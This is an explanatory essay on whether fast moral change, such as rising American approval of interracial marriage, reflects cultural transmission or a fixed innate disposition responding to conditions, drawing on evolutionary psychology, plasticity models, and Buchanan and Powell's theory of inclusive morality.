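# Rapid moral change as the conditional expression of a fixed innate moral psychology

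## Why might fast moral change not show that values come from culture?

When the polling company Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black people and white people, 4% said yes. By 2021, 94% did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. More people disapproved than approved until 1983, and a majority first approved in 1997 (Gallup, *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*). The whole change happened within one lifetime, since someone who was 20 in 1958 was 83 in 2021. Some of the rise may reflect a growing reluctance to admit disapproval to an interviewer, but that reluctance is also a moral change.

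People commonly take shifts of this size as evidence that moral values come from culture. On this view, children learn values from parents, peers, schools and the media, so a society that starts teaching something different ends up with different values. Another explanation is that people's innate moral psychology stayed the same while the conditions it responds to changed, such as safety, wealth, disease and threats from other groups. Both explanations fit the polls, but they imply different outcomes if those conditions reversed.

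### The usual inference

Set out in steps, the argument for culture runs like this:

1. Moral attitudes changed a great deal within two or three generations.
2. The population's genes did not change to any comparable extent in that time.
3. So the attitudes that changed were not innate.
4. So culture carries them.

Step 2 holds. If one inherited difference decided how people answered Gallup, and children always took after their parents, a rise in approval from 4% to 94% in three generations would have required approvers to have about seven times as many children as everyone else in each generation. A rise in two generations would have required about nineteen times as many. No such difference in family size occurred. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) accept this part of the argument outright in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology (the study of the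 mind as a product of natural selection). They write that rapid historical change refutes the racialist idea that groups behave differently because they differ genetically, as do the many cases of children who grow up in a society other than the one they were born into.

Tooby and Cosmides object to the inference that follows. By their account, social scientists reasoned that infants are much the same everywhere, that adults differ enormously, and that a "constant" cannot explain a "variable", and so concluded that human nature does not cause adult thought or historical change. Tooby and Cosmides call this outlook the Standard Social Science Model. They are its opponents, and they admit that their sketch leaves out real differences among hundreds of bodies of work. Still, step 3 above is a version of the same argument, and people who make it are easy to find.

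Step 3 follows only if an innate disposition has the same output everywhere. Here, an innate disposition is a tendency that members of a species reliably develop without learning its content from others. Such a tendency can produce different results in different surroundings. Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, gives the example of grasshoppers, many species of which have a green form and a dark form. A grasshopper on burnt ground grows a dark body, which predators find harder to spot, and one on grass grows a green body. If the offspring of dark parents end up in a grassy field, they become green adults. A population can therefore change colour within a generation of a fire without any genetic change, and no grasshopper learns its colour from another. The genes fix how colour depends on the surroundings, a relationship that biologists call a reaction norm.

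The slogan about constants and variables confuses a fixed attitude with a fixed rule that produces attitudes. If an innate rule *f* links the conditions people live in, *c*, to an attitude, *a*, then *a* = *f*(*c*). A constant *a* cannot explain change, but a constant *f* can, provided that *c* changes. Anyone who explains a moral change this way must identify a condition that changed in the right direction before the attitude did. Stable genes are consistent with the conditional account, but they are not evidence for it on their own.

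Step 4 is also flawed, because an attitude can vary without anyone having taught it, as grasshopper colour does. Tooby and Cosmides call "equating the variable with the learned" a non sequitur. People may also reason their way to a new view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that natural selection could have given people the capacity for moral judgment while leaving them to work out the content of some judgments for themselves, roughly as they do in physics. Belief in equal human dignity might be one such judgment. Since people pass arguments to one another, views reached by reasoning will often be hard to tell apart from those acquired through ordinary learning.

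### Evoked and transmitted culture

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish evoked culture from transmitted culture. Evoked culture consists of differences between groups that arise because the same innate mechanisms respond to different conditions. Transmitted culture consists of differences that arise because people learn different things from one another.

They illustrate the first with a thought experiment in which extraterrestrials replace every human being with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox has thousands of songs, a clock, a device that measures latitude and longitude, and a circuit that chooses a song based on the place, date and time. The jukeboxes in Rio would all play one song, and the jukeboxes in Beijing would all play another. The songs would change over time, and a jukebox carried from Rio to Beijing would seem to adopt the local fashion. An observer would see all the patterns that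 usually prompt talk of culture, even though no jukebox had learned anything from another. The songs were already stored in each jukebox, and its location only affected which one played.

A child who moves to another society and grows up with its values gains new living conditions as well as new teachers. The move looks like strong evidence for learning, but it cannot by itself separate the effects of the two. Similarly, a jukebox that chooses songs by location would play a different song after being moved, even though its records stayed the same.

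The jukebox argument shows that likeness within groups, difference between groups and change over time could arise without transmission, so they do not prove it. It leaves open whether human beings work that way, and Tooby and Cosmides call the case "unrealistically extreme", the opposite of a mind that takes all its content from outside. Clear human examples tend to lie outside morality. In one that Nettle discusses, people in populations prone to food shortage prefer larger bodies in a mate, while people in affluent Western populations prefer thinner ones. Nelson and Morrison (2005) found that male students in an affluent Western setting preferred fatter bodies when hungry than after a meal, and that making them feel short of money had a similar effect. The effect of one missed meal falls far short of explaining a difference between societies, but the students had presumably grown up with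 much the same ideals of beauty, so different teaching is unlikely to explain the results.

Nettle also says that such mechanisms can evolve only if each state of the environment recurred over evolutionary time and the best response to it was the same each time. Food shortage meets these conditions, and infection and attack by neighbours plausibly do too. But natural selection cannot have given people an innate attitude to marriage between Black and white Americans, because the racial line between them is a recent product of particular laws and customs. If the conditional account applies to the Gallup figures at all, the innate part must be something more general, such as a readiness to welcome or shun outsiders, and people would still have to learn who counts as an outsider.

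Tooby and Cosmides expected something close to this mixed picture. Drought, war, migration or abundance might evoke new attitudes and goals in many members of a group at once. People would still get ideas from one another, but the conditions would determine which new ideas became appealing and spread, and which old ones lost their appeal and died out.

Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, go further and argue that culture is always both evoked and transmitted. They give three reasons why the jukebox is too poor a model:

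- Experience changes the mechanisms themselves. Learning to read, for instance, puts brain circuits that evolved for recognising objects to work on letters.
- People respond to one another, so small accidents of who met whom can send two nearly identical communities down very different paths within a few decades.
- Cultural products alter the environment of those who come later. An institution changes everybody's payoffs as soon as people know its rules.

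The second and third of these are hard to reconcile with a purely conditional account of morality, since they mean that two societies in identical conditions today could hold different values because of their histories. They are just as hard to reconcile with the view that minds receive culture passively. On Nettle and Heintz's view, even straightforward teaching works by triggering evolved mechanisms in the learner, who interprets and sometimes rejects what others offer. The question about any particular moral change is therefore how much of it the conditions explain after accounting for what people learned.

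### Rules, conditional dispositions and learning

Arguments about "innate morality" often go wrong because they confuse three different positions that go by that name. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Prinz offers useful animal comparisons, although he uses them to argue that morality is not innate in any of these three senses.

The first position is that people have fixed moral rules that hold in every society, much as certain insect behaviours run the same way whatever happens. Rapid change is strong evidence against this, and so is variation between societies, of which Prinz gives many examples. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average, but among the Machiguenga of Peru the average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%.

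A fixed conditional disposition works like sex change in the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that lives in harems. When the male leader of a harem dies, the largest female becomes male, so the species has two settings and circumstances select between them. Refuting fixed rules therefore doesn't refute conditional dispositions, as the ultimatum game illustrates. Prinz notes that the Machiguenga live by foraging and small family farming and depend little on people outside the family, while societies that rely on trade, large farms or hunting big game tend to make more equal offers in the game. He concludes that cultures promote reciprocity where their economies need it. A defender of conditional dispositions could attribute the same pattern to one innate rule, roughly "share more with strangers when you depend on them", and the offers alone can't show which explanation is right.

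The remaining position is that people acquire morality through a general ability to learn whatever others teach. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos, though pigeons have no instinct for the piano. Prinz thinks morality is largely learned this way, with some help from capacities that evolved for other purposes. On his account, caregivers punish a child or withdraw affection, and the child comes to feel bad about the forbidden act. People also have feelings about their feelings and can imagine themselves in a victim's place. Every society builds a morality from these materials because it needs rules to hold together. Cecilia Heyes similarly objects that moral psychologists treat nature and nurture as the only sources of development and leave out culture, which she considers a third.

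Conditional dispositions and general learning are easy to confuse because both allow morals to vary and change quickly, but they differ in where the content of those morals comes from. If people simply absorb what others teach, a society could in principle raise generous and tolerant children during a famine through consistent teaching. The famine should make that teaching less effective if a conditional disposition is at work.

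Prinz's serious objection to any switch-like account of morality is that moral variation has no visible limit. There are countless rules about suffering and countless ways to arrange a hierarchy, and neither looks like a switch with a few positions. This is persuasive against the idea that evolution stored particular moral codes for different conditions to activate. It is weaker against the idea of a coarser innate disposition that governs how far moral concern reaches or how harshly people treat nonconformity, with learned norms filling in the detail. But the coarser the innate part is, the more of morality has to come from culture.

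### Older models of innate but variable morality

The idea that morality could be both innate and variable is not new. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, describe two research programmes that come close to the conditional account. One is the search for a universal moral grammar, and the other is the proposal that people are predisposed to moralise certain kinds of behaviour.

The grammar programme borrows from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. On his theory, all human languages share a set of principles with a few open settings, or parameters. One parameter might fix whether prepositions come before or after their nouns, and the speech a child hears sets it. A moral equivalent could be a built-in rule against harm that leaves open whom it protects. Prinz groups grammatical parameters with the wrasse because both have few settings, but the inputs that determine the setting matter more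 here. A parameter is set by examples of the practice the child is acquiring, so children normally end up with the same setting as the adults around them. A child of English speakers learns English whether the country is at peace or at war. A conditional disposition responds to conditions such as danger or plenty, which need not resemble the attitude they produce. Parameters on their own would thus tend to keep a society's morals stable, and a rapid shift would need some other cause.

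The second programme works through biases on learning. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph (2004) proposed four innate domains (suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity), each with its own family of emotions. People everywhere readily form rules in these domains, and culture determines what the rules are. Another version, one of three nativist programmes that Rex (2016) distinguishes, puts the bias in the spread of norms, so that some catch on more easily than others. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, offer a tentative hypothesis about the innate machinery behind norms in general, which leaves still more of the content to the surrounding group. All of these can explain why similar norms keep appearing in unrelated societies. But a bias that is the same in every environment cannot by itself explain why morals loosen in one decade and tighten in another.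 Explaining that change requires the strength or direction of the bias to depend on conditions, which leads back to the mixed account, in which a conditional disposition acts on learned material.

The difference also matters to developers who want AI systems to act on human values, because they need to know how much of human morality they would have to reproduce. If a few conditional rules generate most of it, it might be possible to build in the rules and supply the conditions. If it depends mostly on transmitted content, a system would need a large body of learned norms, concepts and judgments about cases. Showing that a mechanism is innate would not settle this, because an innate mechanism can still contain a lot of content, as the jukebox contains thousands of songs. The simpler approach could work only if the human rule resembles the grasshopper's, with few outputs and simple cues.

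## How can one unchanged disposition produce opposite moral attitudes?

Biologists draw a reaction norm as a line on a graph, with the state of the environment along the bottom and the resulting trait up the side. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909, after working on water fleas. A flat line means the trait is the same in every environment, a sloping line means it varies with conditions, and a stepped line, like the grasshopper's, means it changes from one form to another at a particular point. If people's attitudes to outsiders follow a stepped line, with the level of danger along the bottom, a safe generation and a frightened one could hold opposite views with the same genes.

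Populations of one species can differ in how their behavior responds to the environment. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, describe a study of soapberry bugs by Carroll and Corneli. In Oklahoma the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have encountered. In Florida the ratio is steadier, and males guard a fixed amount. They failed to adjust even when the researchers exposed them to varied ratios in the laboratory. So plasticity evolves in some places and not in others, and anyone who claims it for human morality has to argue that our ancestors' environments also varied unpredictably between generations.

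### When plasticity pays

According to *Interacting Effects of Phenotypic Plasticity and Evolution on Population Persistence*, a paper on how populations cope with climate change, natural selection favours plasticity when:

- the environment varies in time or space
- different traits do best in different environments, and no single trait does best in all of them
- reliable cues let organisms respond effectively.

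The speed of the variation also matters. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) summarises the standard theory, in which conditions should change too fast between generations for genes to keep up, but slowly enough within a lifetime for early experience to be a useful guide.

Fawcett and Frankenhuis explain that when the environment is uncertain and offers no good cues, selection may instead favour bet-hedging, in which parents spread their risk, for example by having offspring of several types. Some models end with a mixture of individuals who respond to conditions and individuals who don't. Experiments on the importance of predictability have given mixed results. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* cites one in which an alga became less plastic under unpredictable conditions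 and another in which a species of fruit fly stayed as plastic as before.

The machinery for plasticity must also not reduce an organism's fitness too much, and the evidence on this is puzzling. An organism that could produce the best trait in every environment ought to displace its rivals, yet *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* describes most species as having a range of fixed types instead. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, cite a synthesis of plant transplant experiments in which about half the traits showed no significant plasticity. One explanation is that plasticity itself reduces fitness, because an organism has to maintain sensory and regulatory equipment and spend effort gathering information. Biologists test this by raising the same genotypes in two environments and checking whether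 the more plastic ones do worse than less plastic ones that show the same trait, but they rarely find such a difference.

De Lisle and Rowe argue that differences in condition could hide the cost of plasticity. If individuals with more resources can sustain more plasticity, the most plastic individuals will also tend to be the healthiest, and plasticity will look free or even beneficial. They show this only with models, so the costs may really be tiny. A switch in attitudes to strangers would presumably use senses and fears that people already have, which suggests a low cost, but that is a guess.

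A different kind of loss comes from having the wrong trait. *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* attributes this mismatch to unreliable cues and to the time a trait takes to develop. Delay is a bigger problem for body parts such as armour than for behaviour and attitudes, but unreliable cues are a problem for both.

### A worked example: whether to trust strangers

Invented numbers make these conditions easier to see. Suppose that trusting a harmless stranger gains a person 1 unit of reproductive success, perhaps through trade, and that trusting a hostile one loses 10. Refusing to deal with strangers yields 0. If *p* is the share of strangers who are hostile, trust yields on average

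(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Now suppose that people live in either safe or dangerous places, which have been equally common over evolutionary time. In a safe place 5% of strangers are hostile, and in a dangerous place 15% are.

| Strategy | Safe place | Dangerous place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 0.45 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
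| Always exclude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch, never misreading the place | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Switch, reading the place correctly 75% of the time | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| Switch, reading the place correctly 55% of the time | 0.25 | −0.29 | −0.02 |

Someone who judges correctly with probability *r* whether a place is safe gains 0.45*r* in a safe place and loses 0.65(1 − *r*) in a dangerous one, for an average of 0.55*r* − 0.325. This beats constant exclusion only when *r* is above about 59%, so switching on cues that are slightly better than chance is worse than always excluding. If the machinery for switching lowers the payoff by 0.05 per meeting, the person must be right about 68% of the time. If it lowers the payoff by 0.225, even someone who is always right does no better than constant exclusion.

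The mix of safe and dangerous places also matters. If nine places in ten were safe, constant trust would average 0.34, and a switcher would have to read the place correctly more than 86% of the time to do better. If nine in ten were dangerous, the switcher would have to be right more than 93% of the time to beat constant exclusion. A conditional disposition is therefore most likely to evolve where neither kind of place was much more common than the other. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, found a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, whose two states could stand for danger and safety. When cues were right only 55% of the time and one state was more likely from the start, the organisms largely ignored the cues and developed to suit the more likely state.

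The example rests on several assumptions:

- Nobody can tell which individual strangers are hostile, so the only thing to learn is what kind of place this is.
- A person misreads safe and dangerous places equally often.
- Losses add up and never kill.
- Strangers don't become more hostile because people exclude them, and nobody cares what the neighbours do.

The model's biggest simplification is that it concerns dealings with strangers, while inclusivist morality grants them moral standing. A person can refuse to trade with someone and still think it wrong to rob them. The example therefore covers morality only if the feelings that govern trust also govern moral standing, which needs separate evidence. More generally, *Can impulsivity evolve in response to childhood environmental harshness?*, which discusses the claim that a hard childhood makes adults impulsive, points out that psychologists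 who propose human plasticity have paid little attention to the biological literature on the subject. The arithmetic here shows only that selection could favour a switch.

### Why exclusion can outlast the danger

In the example, a mistaken act of trust does ten times as much harm as a mistaken exclusion. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the general rule for defences such as fear, pain and coughing. If a defence gives complete protection, it is worth using whenever the probability of danger exceeds the harm from using the defence divided by the harm from going without it. In his example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and failing to flee from a lion does harm equal to 10,000 calories, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For a noise at that limit, 99 flights in 100 are needless, but the animal is still behaving correctly.

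The same thing happens with strangers. In the dangerous place, excluding them is the better policy, even though 85 of every 100 are harmless. Trusting strangers in a dangerous place loses 0.65 per meeting, while excluding them in a safe one forgoes only 0.45. Someone who can't tell which kind of place they are in should therefore exclude strangers, and trust them only when more than 59% sure that the place is safe.

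This explains why people might be too wary on average, but it doesn't fully explain why exclusion persists for years after a danger has passed. Exclusion also persists because people who avoid strangers stop learning about them. Suppose someone thinks their surroundings are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then has one hostile encounter. Hostile strangers are three times as common in dangerous places, so the odds that this place is dangerous are now three to one. Each harmless meeting lowers those odds by only about a tenth. It would take fourteen in a row before trusting strangers was the better choice again, and someone who avoids strangers won't have that many.

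Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, modeled this with a fox that finds burrows. A burrow holds either a rabbit, which is a gain, or a badger, which is a loss, and walking past yields zero. The fox doesn't know whether badgers are common in its area. Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best possible strategy, including the value of digging just to find out, and then what a population of foxes using it would believe after 20 burrows. Where badgers were common, only 0.2% of the foxes wrongly thought them rare, because foxes that made this mistake kept digging and soon discovered it. Where badgers were rare, 11.1% wrongly thought them common, mostly because they had met a few early on and stopped digging. With a more optimistic strategy, more of these pessimists would have discovered their mistake,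 but the foxes would have gained less overall.

The exact percentages depend on gain and loss being equal and on badgers being in either a quarter or three quarters of the burrows. The loop also appears in people, at least in clinical cases. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, describe patients with anxiety disorders whose avoidance maintains their anxiety by stopping them from confronting their mistaken beliefs about threats.

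For moral attitudes, the loop predicts that exclusion spreads quickly when danger appears and fades slowly after the danger passes. It should fade faster where people can learn about outsiders without taking a risk, for instance by watching neighbours trade with them. Without this second prediction, a supporter of the conditional account could explain away any society that stayed hostile in good times by saying that its people hadn't yet noticed that the danger had passed.

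### Attitudes set in youth and attitudes that keep switching

The example so far leaves open whether a person switches once or many times. In developmental plasticity, conditions early in life set a trait that changes little afterwards, whereas a facultative response can switch back and forth throughout life. Fawcett and Frankenhuis mention a cichlid fish whose males, at any age, change their social behaviour and reproductive physiology within minutes of a change in their group.

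The two kinds of plasticity predict different histories. Suppose a dangerous country becomes safe overnight and stays safe, attitudes are set at about age 15, and pollsters interview equal numbers of people of every age from 18 to 77. For three years the polls show no change, because everyone interviewed grew up in danger. After that, each year one of the sixty year-groups is replaced by one that grew up in safety. Half the adults hold the new attitude after about 33 years, and all of them do after about 63. During the transition, young and old disagree, although no adult has changed their mind. If the danger returns, the same slow process runs in reverse, and people who grew up in safety stay tolerant through the crisis.

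With a facultative response, adults of all ages shift together as soon as they notice that conditions have changed. A war or a famine would harden people who had been tolerant for decades, and peace would soften them again, subject to the learning problem described above. An adult who emigrated from a dangerous country to a safe one would change too. Comparing Gallup's 1958 and 2021 polls on interracial marriage can't separate these possibilities, since few people old enough to answer the first were still answering in 2021. That would require following the same age groups over time.

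Many real traits fall between the two. Walasek and colleagues (2025) describe a freshwater snail that thickens its shell when predators are present and can fully undo the thickening only if the predators disappear early in its development. They also describe a water flea, *Daphnia barbata*, that can dismantle its defences against tadpole shrimps but not its defences against a predatory insect. The distinction matters for Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory of moral progress, which uses the water flea as its model. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, suggests that a facultative response would suit their theory better.

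Theory gives some idea of which kind to expect in people. A trait that sets early tends to suit an adult only if adulthood resembles childhood. *Developmental plasticity*, a paper linking evolution and human health, argues that adulthood often differs from childhood in long-lived animals, because conditions can change several times within one life. Fawcett and Frankenhuis, however, expect plasticity to decline with age in fairly stable environments, because older individuals already know a lot about where they live. Individuals whose early cues all agree may lose their plasticity sooner than those whose cues conflict. If this holds for moral attitudes, the attitudes of people who grew up in unbroken peace or unbroken war should be harder to change later than those of people who experienced both as children.

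In the 2022 model by Walasek and colleagues, where conditions fluctuate during development, organisms were especially sensitive to cues at certain ages but always kept some plasticity late in development. In *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, a simulation study, reversible plasticity evolved when conditions changed fast. The 2025 model by Walasek and colleagues shows that reversibility can evolve even when conditions stay the same throughout life, because an organism that begins uncertain may need to undo an early mistake. We can reasonably expect human attitudes to follow a similar pattern, with everyone shifting somewhat and the young shifting most.

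Some models of social learning also predict a long lag. In the models that Nettle summarises, copying others is most useful where finding out for oneself is difficult or risky, and the more difficult or risky it is, the longer a tradition outlasts the conditions that suited it. Some meat taboos last for centuries, plausibly because testing them risks a serious infection, while lasting taboos on fruit are rare. Testing whether strangers are hostile is risky too, so people might inherit their elders' caution and be slow to drop it. If the attitude is conditional, age patterns can show which kind of plasticity is involved, but they can't show that it is conditional.

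### How gradual change can produce a sudden shift

When a disposition switches at a threshold, a small change in conditions can reverse a person's attitude. In the trust example, a fall in the share of strangers who are hostile from 10% to 8% reverses the best policy, while a fall from 30% to 10% doesn't change it. If everyone had the same information and payoffs, the whole population would switch at once. In practice, people differ in what they have seen and what they stand to lose, so they would switch at different times as conditions pass their individual thresholds.

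Conformity can make the change abrupt again. Nettle uses bacteria as a simple example of organisms that respond to each other as well as to their surroundings. Some bacteria can form a biofilm, a structured colony attached to a surface, but a bacterium would gain nothing by trying to build one alone. Each bacterium releases signal molecules and releases more when it detects those of others. When the concentration is high enough, the population switches to forming a biofilm.

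The trust example assumed that nobody cares what the neighbours do. Suppose instead that a person loses 0.3 per meeting for acting differently from everyone else, and proportionally less if only some people disagree. Where everyone excludes strangers, the first person to trust them loses the full 0.3, so trust is worthwhile only if 1 − 11*p* is above 0.3, that is, if fewer than 6.4% of strangers are hostile. Where everyone already trusts strangers, the first person to exclude them loses the 0.3, so exclusion is worthwhile only if more than 11.8% are hostile.

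If the share of hostile strangers falls slowly from 12% to 6%, people keep distrusting strangers for most of the decline, then all switch to trust just above 6%. Had they ignored each other's disapproval, trust would have been the better choice from 9% onwards. In a more realistic population, the people who care least about disapproval switch first, and each switch makes it easier for the next person. Polls would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise in trust, with no sudden event to account for it.

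When between 6.4% and 11.8% of strangers are hostile, both attitudes are stable. Two societies with the same share of hostile strangers could therefore hold opposite views because one used to be dangerous and the other used to be safe. This quantifies Nettle and Heintz's point that history can separate communities in identical conditions. It also complicates the conditional account, since present conditions no longer predict attitudes on their own. The speed test becomes less clear too, because people who could each switch in a day may keep their attitudes for years while they wait for one another. A sudden change also does not show that an innate switch caused it, because a population that learned all its attitudes could behave in the same way if people were worse off when they disagreed.

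### Prepared alternatives or open-ended learning?

All of this would also apply to people who had no innate switch but had learned, from experience or from others, that trusting strangers is unwise in dangerous places. Like the jukebox, an innate switch selects among responses already stored, whereas open-ended learning creates responses from experience. Nettle gives carpet design as an example of open-ended learning. Natural selection can't have stored every possible pattern in the brain, so weavers must learn theirs.

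As with offers in the ultimatum game, a match between customs and conditions doesn't show whether the customs come from an evolved mechanism or from copying. Matrilineal societies, which pass property through the female line, tend to start passing wealth to sons once they acquire cattle. Nettle thinks an evolved mechanism could explain this, but parents who copied prosperous neighbours might end up doing the same.

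Biologists also recognise a middle case, called prepared learning, in which animals must learn a link but learn some links much more easily than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* gives the example of the Garcia effect, in which rats readily associate stomach illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. Selection can produce such biases. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what newly born and hatched animals know, describes experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of fruit flies. How reliable each pairing had been for earlier generations affected what later generations learned. By analogy, a child might be born without hostility to outsiders and yet learn from one lesson that they are dangerous, while needing many to learn that they are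 kind.

Testing how people respond to a cue they have never been taught about would separate these possibilities. Several animal species already pass this sort of test, since they recognise predators innately. To test human morality, researchers would need a cue that signalled danger or scarcity throughout human evolution but that participants had never linked to outsiders through teaching or experience. They would then vary the cue and measure attitudes to outsiders. Prepared alternatives predict a shift in the right direction on first exposure. Open-ended learning predicts no consistent shift, because participants have nothing to learn from yet. Prepared learning also predicts no shift at first, but participants then taught that the cue means outsiders are dangerous should learn faster than those taught that it means outsiders are safe.

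It is hard to test whether a cue triggers an innate response, because participants may have been taught to respond that way. Parents, preachers and newspapers have often blamed foreigners for disease, so participants who become warier of immigrants after reading about an epidemic may be repeating what they were taught. Hunger is a better cue, since few people are taught to distrust strangers when they are hungry, and a missed meal was enough to change the preferences of Nelson and Morrison's students. The best test would use participants from a community whose religion tells the hungry to share with strangers, because any distrust that hunger caused would go against what they had learned.

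## What do Buchanan and Powell claim about inclusive morality?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell apply adaptive plasticity to morality, using the water flea as their model. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that exclusivist morality is a plastic response to signs of threat from other groups, which people detect as they develop. They set out the argument at length in their 2018 book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*.

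Buchanan and Powell wrote against thinkers they call evoconservatives. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, count Jonathan Haidt and Francis Fukuyama among them. Evoconservatives argue that because human morality evolved in small, competing groups, people care easily about insiders but find it hard to care about anyone else. They conclude that moral concern can expand only so far. Sauer (2019) explains in *Butchering Benevolence* that some of them think progressive societies have already passed that limit.

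Buchanan and Powell accept much of this history but reject the conclusion. Many people now grant moral standing to beings who can't cooperate with them, such as animals and people with the most severe disabilities. They argue that this would not have happened if morality did nothing except help groups cooperate and compete.

### Armour, cues and the dial

Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so in safe water a flea does better without it. Buchanan and Powell propose that people develop exclusivist morality in the same way, when they detect cues that reliably went with four dangers in the past: attack by other groups, exploitation, competition for resources, and disease. But people who are hostile to their neighbours lose trade, marriage partners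 and allies, and they risk wars that harm both sides. Exclusivist tendencies should therefore be weaker where cues of threat are missing, or where the chances for cooperation outweigh them.

A flea has to sense its predators, whereas people can also hear about a threat from others. Buchanan and Powell count the resulting beliefs as detections. Learning from others means people don't have to encounter a threat themselves, but it makes false alarms more likely. It also lets a culture change who counts as an outsider, so that people can come to treat a minority in their own society as a foreign threat. If learned beliefs count as detections, however, then hostility learned from one's elders counts as a response to a cue, which makes evoked and transmitted culture hard to tell apart in cases such as the honour culture of the American South.

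Buchanan and Powell first describe the mechanism as a "toggle" but then qualify the comparison, because moralities can be more or less inclusive, and the same morality can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others. They suggest that a reader may prefer to think of a dial, or of a plant that adjusts its growth to the angle of the sun, and say the thrust of the theory is the same either way. But the choice affects what evidence we should expect. If the mechanism works like a dial, attitudes should change gradually, and an abrupt change in the polls would need another cause, such as people waiting for one another to change.

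They also separate hostility to outsiders from favouritism towards insiders. They think favouritism is evolutionarily older and varies less with circumstances, so when threats fade, people may stop hating outsiders but still trust, help and feel for their own group more. This favouritism alone produces a lot of discrimination. Buchanan and Powell add that when prehistoric groups got on with their neighbours, they probably did so out of self-interest. So the flea without its armour corresponds to someone who will trade with foreigners without necessarily believing that they have rights.

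### Inclusion as a luxury good

Three hypotheses build on the model. All of them refer to the "environment of evolutionary adaptation" (EEA), the conditions in which human moral capacities evolved. According to Buchanan and Powell, the harsh conditions in the EEA were severe competition for resources, a lack of institutions for cooperating with other groups, and a high risk of infection and of free-riding by newcomers.

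- Inclusivist morality is a luxury good, in the sense that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome these harsh conditions.
- Inclusivist gains can erode if the harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have.
- Ordinary cognitive biases and bad social practices for forming beliefs can lead people to believe this wrongly, especially when powerful people have an interest in spreading the belief.

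As evidence for the first hypothesis, Buchanan and Powell note that widespread condemnation of slavery and widespread legal protection of animals are recent, and that they roughly followed the growth in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. They also cite hostility to outsiders during economic slumps, wars and epidemics. The timing alone is weak evidence, because literacy, printing and freedom of expression spread in the same period, and Buchanan and Powell think these mattered too.

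Some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists practised vegetarianism without modern wealth, which is awkward for the hypothesis. Buchanan and Powell answer that these traditions didn't lead to widespread legal reform, and that believers may have avoided meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation rather than for the animals' sake. That account of their motives may be true, but it needs evidence about what the believers thought. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any early example of inclusion by attributing it to some other motive.

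The other two hypotheses depend on belief. Sauer points out that belief seems to do all the work, since people who live in harsh conditions without realising it may not become exclusivist at all. Buchanan and Powell give several examples of people spreading a belief in danger:

- White Southerners who resisted school integration in the 1950s and 1960s blamed "outside agitators".
- A teachers' manual in Nazi Germany told teachers to instil the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.
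- Eugenicists described people with supposedly defective genes as a source of infection, and calculated how much wealth they would absorb over the generations.

Buchanan and Powell argue that their theory explains why different movements used the same images of disease, scarcity and free-riding. But propagandists also borrow from one another, and anyone who has lived through an epidemic has good reason to find talk of infection frightening. The shared images are therefore consistent with an evolved response to threat, but they don't show that one exists.

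They also describe two feedback loops. In the first, a group that wrongly thinks its neighbours are hostile may treat them so badly that they become hostile. In the second, security and wealth encourage inclusion, which helps keep a society secure and wealthy. The second loop weakens the test of whether conditions changed before attitudes did, because a case in which attitudes changed first would no longer count clearly against the theory.

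### What favourable conditions leave open

Buchanan and Powell say they are identifying necessary conditions for inclusivist progress, not sufficient ones. Safety and wealth "create a space" for inclusion but do not ensure it. Whether people become more inclusive also depends on, among other things, incentives to cooperate with strangers, technologies that connect separate groups, ways of taking another person's perspective, and better moral concepts and reasoning.

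Their account of the British campaign against slavery shows how much this leaves to culture. They write that Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries was richer and safer than ever before, but that campaigners still had to change people's minds. Freed slaves gave speaking tours and published books and articles, which countered the claim that Africans weren't rational enough to have natural rights. Anti-slavery societies sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions on board, and distributed copies of the drawings. They also supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. All this depended on printing presses and a public that could read. People changed their minds because of what others told and showed them, so the immediate cause was transmitted culture. The innate disposition explains only why the campaign found a receptive audience.

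Buchanan and Powell also give a large role to what they call open-ended normativity. They define it, in a passage Brownstein and Kelly quote, as the capacity to make explicit the norms one has been following and "subject them to rational criticism and revision".

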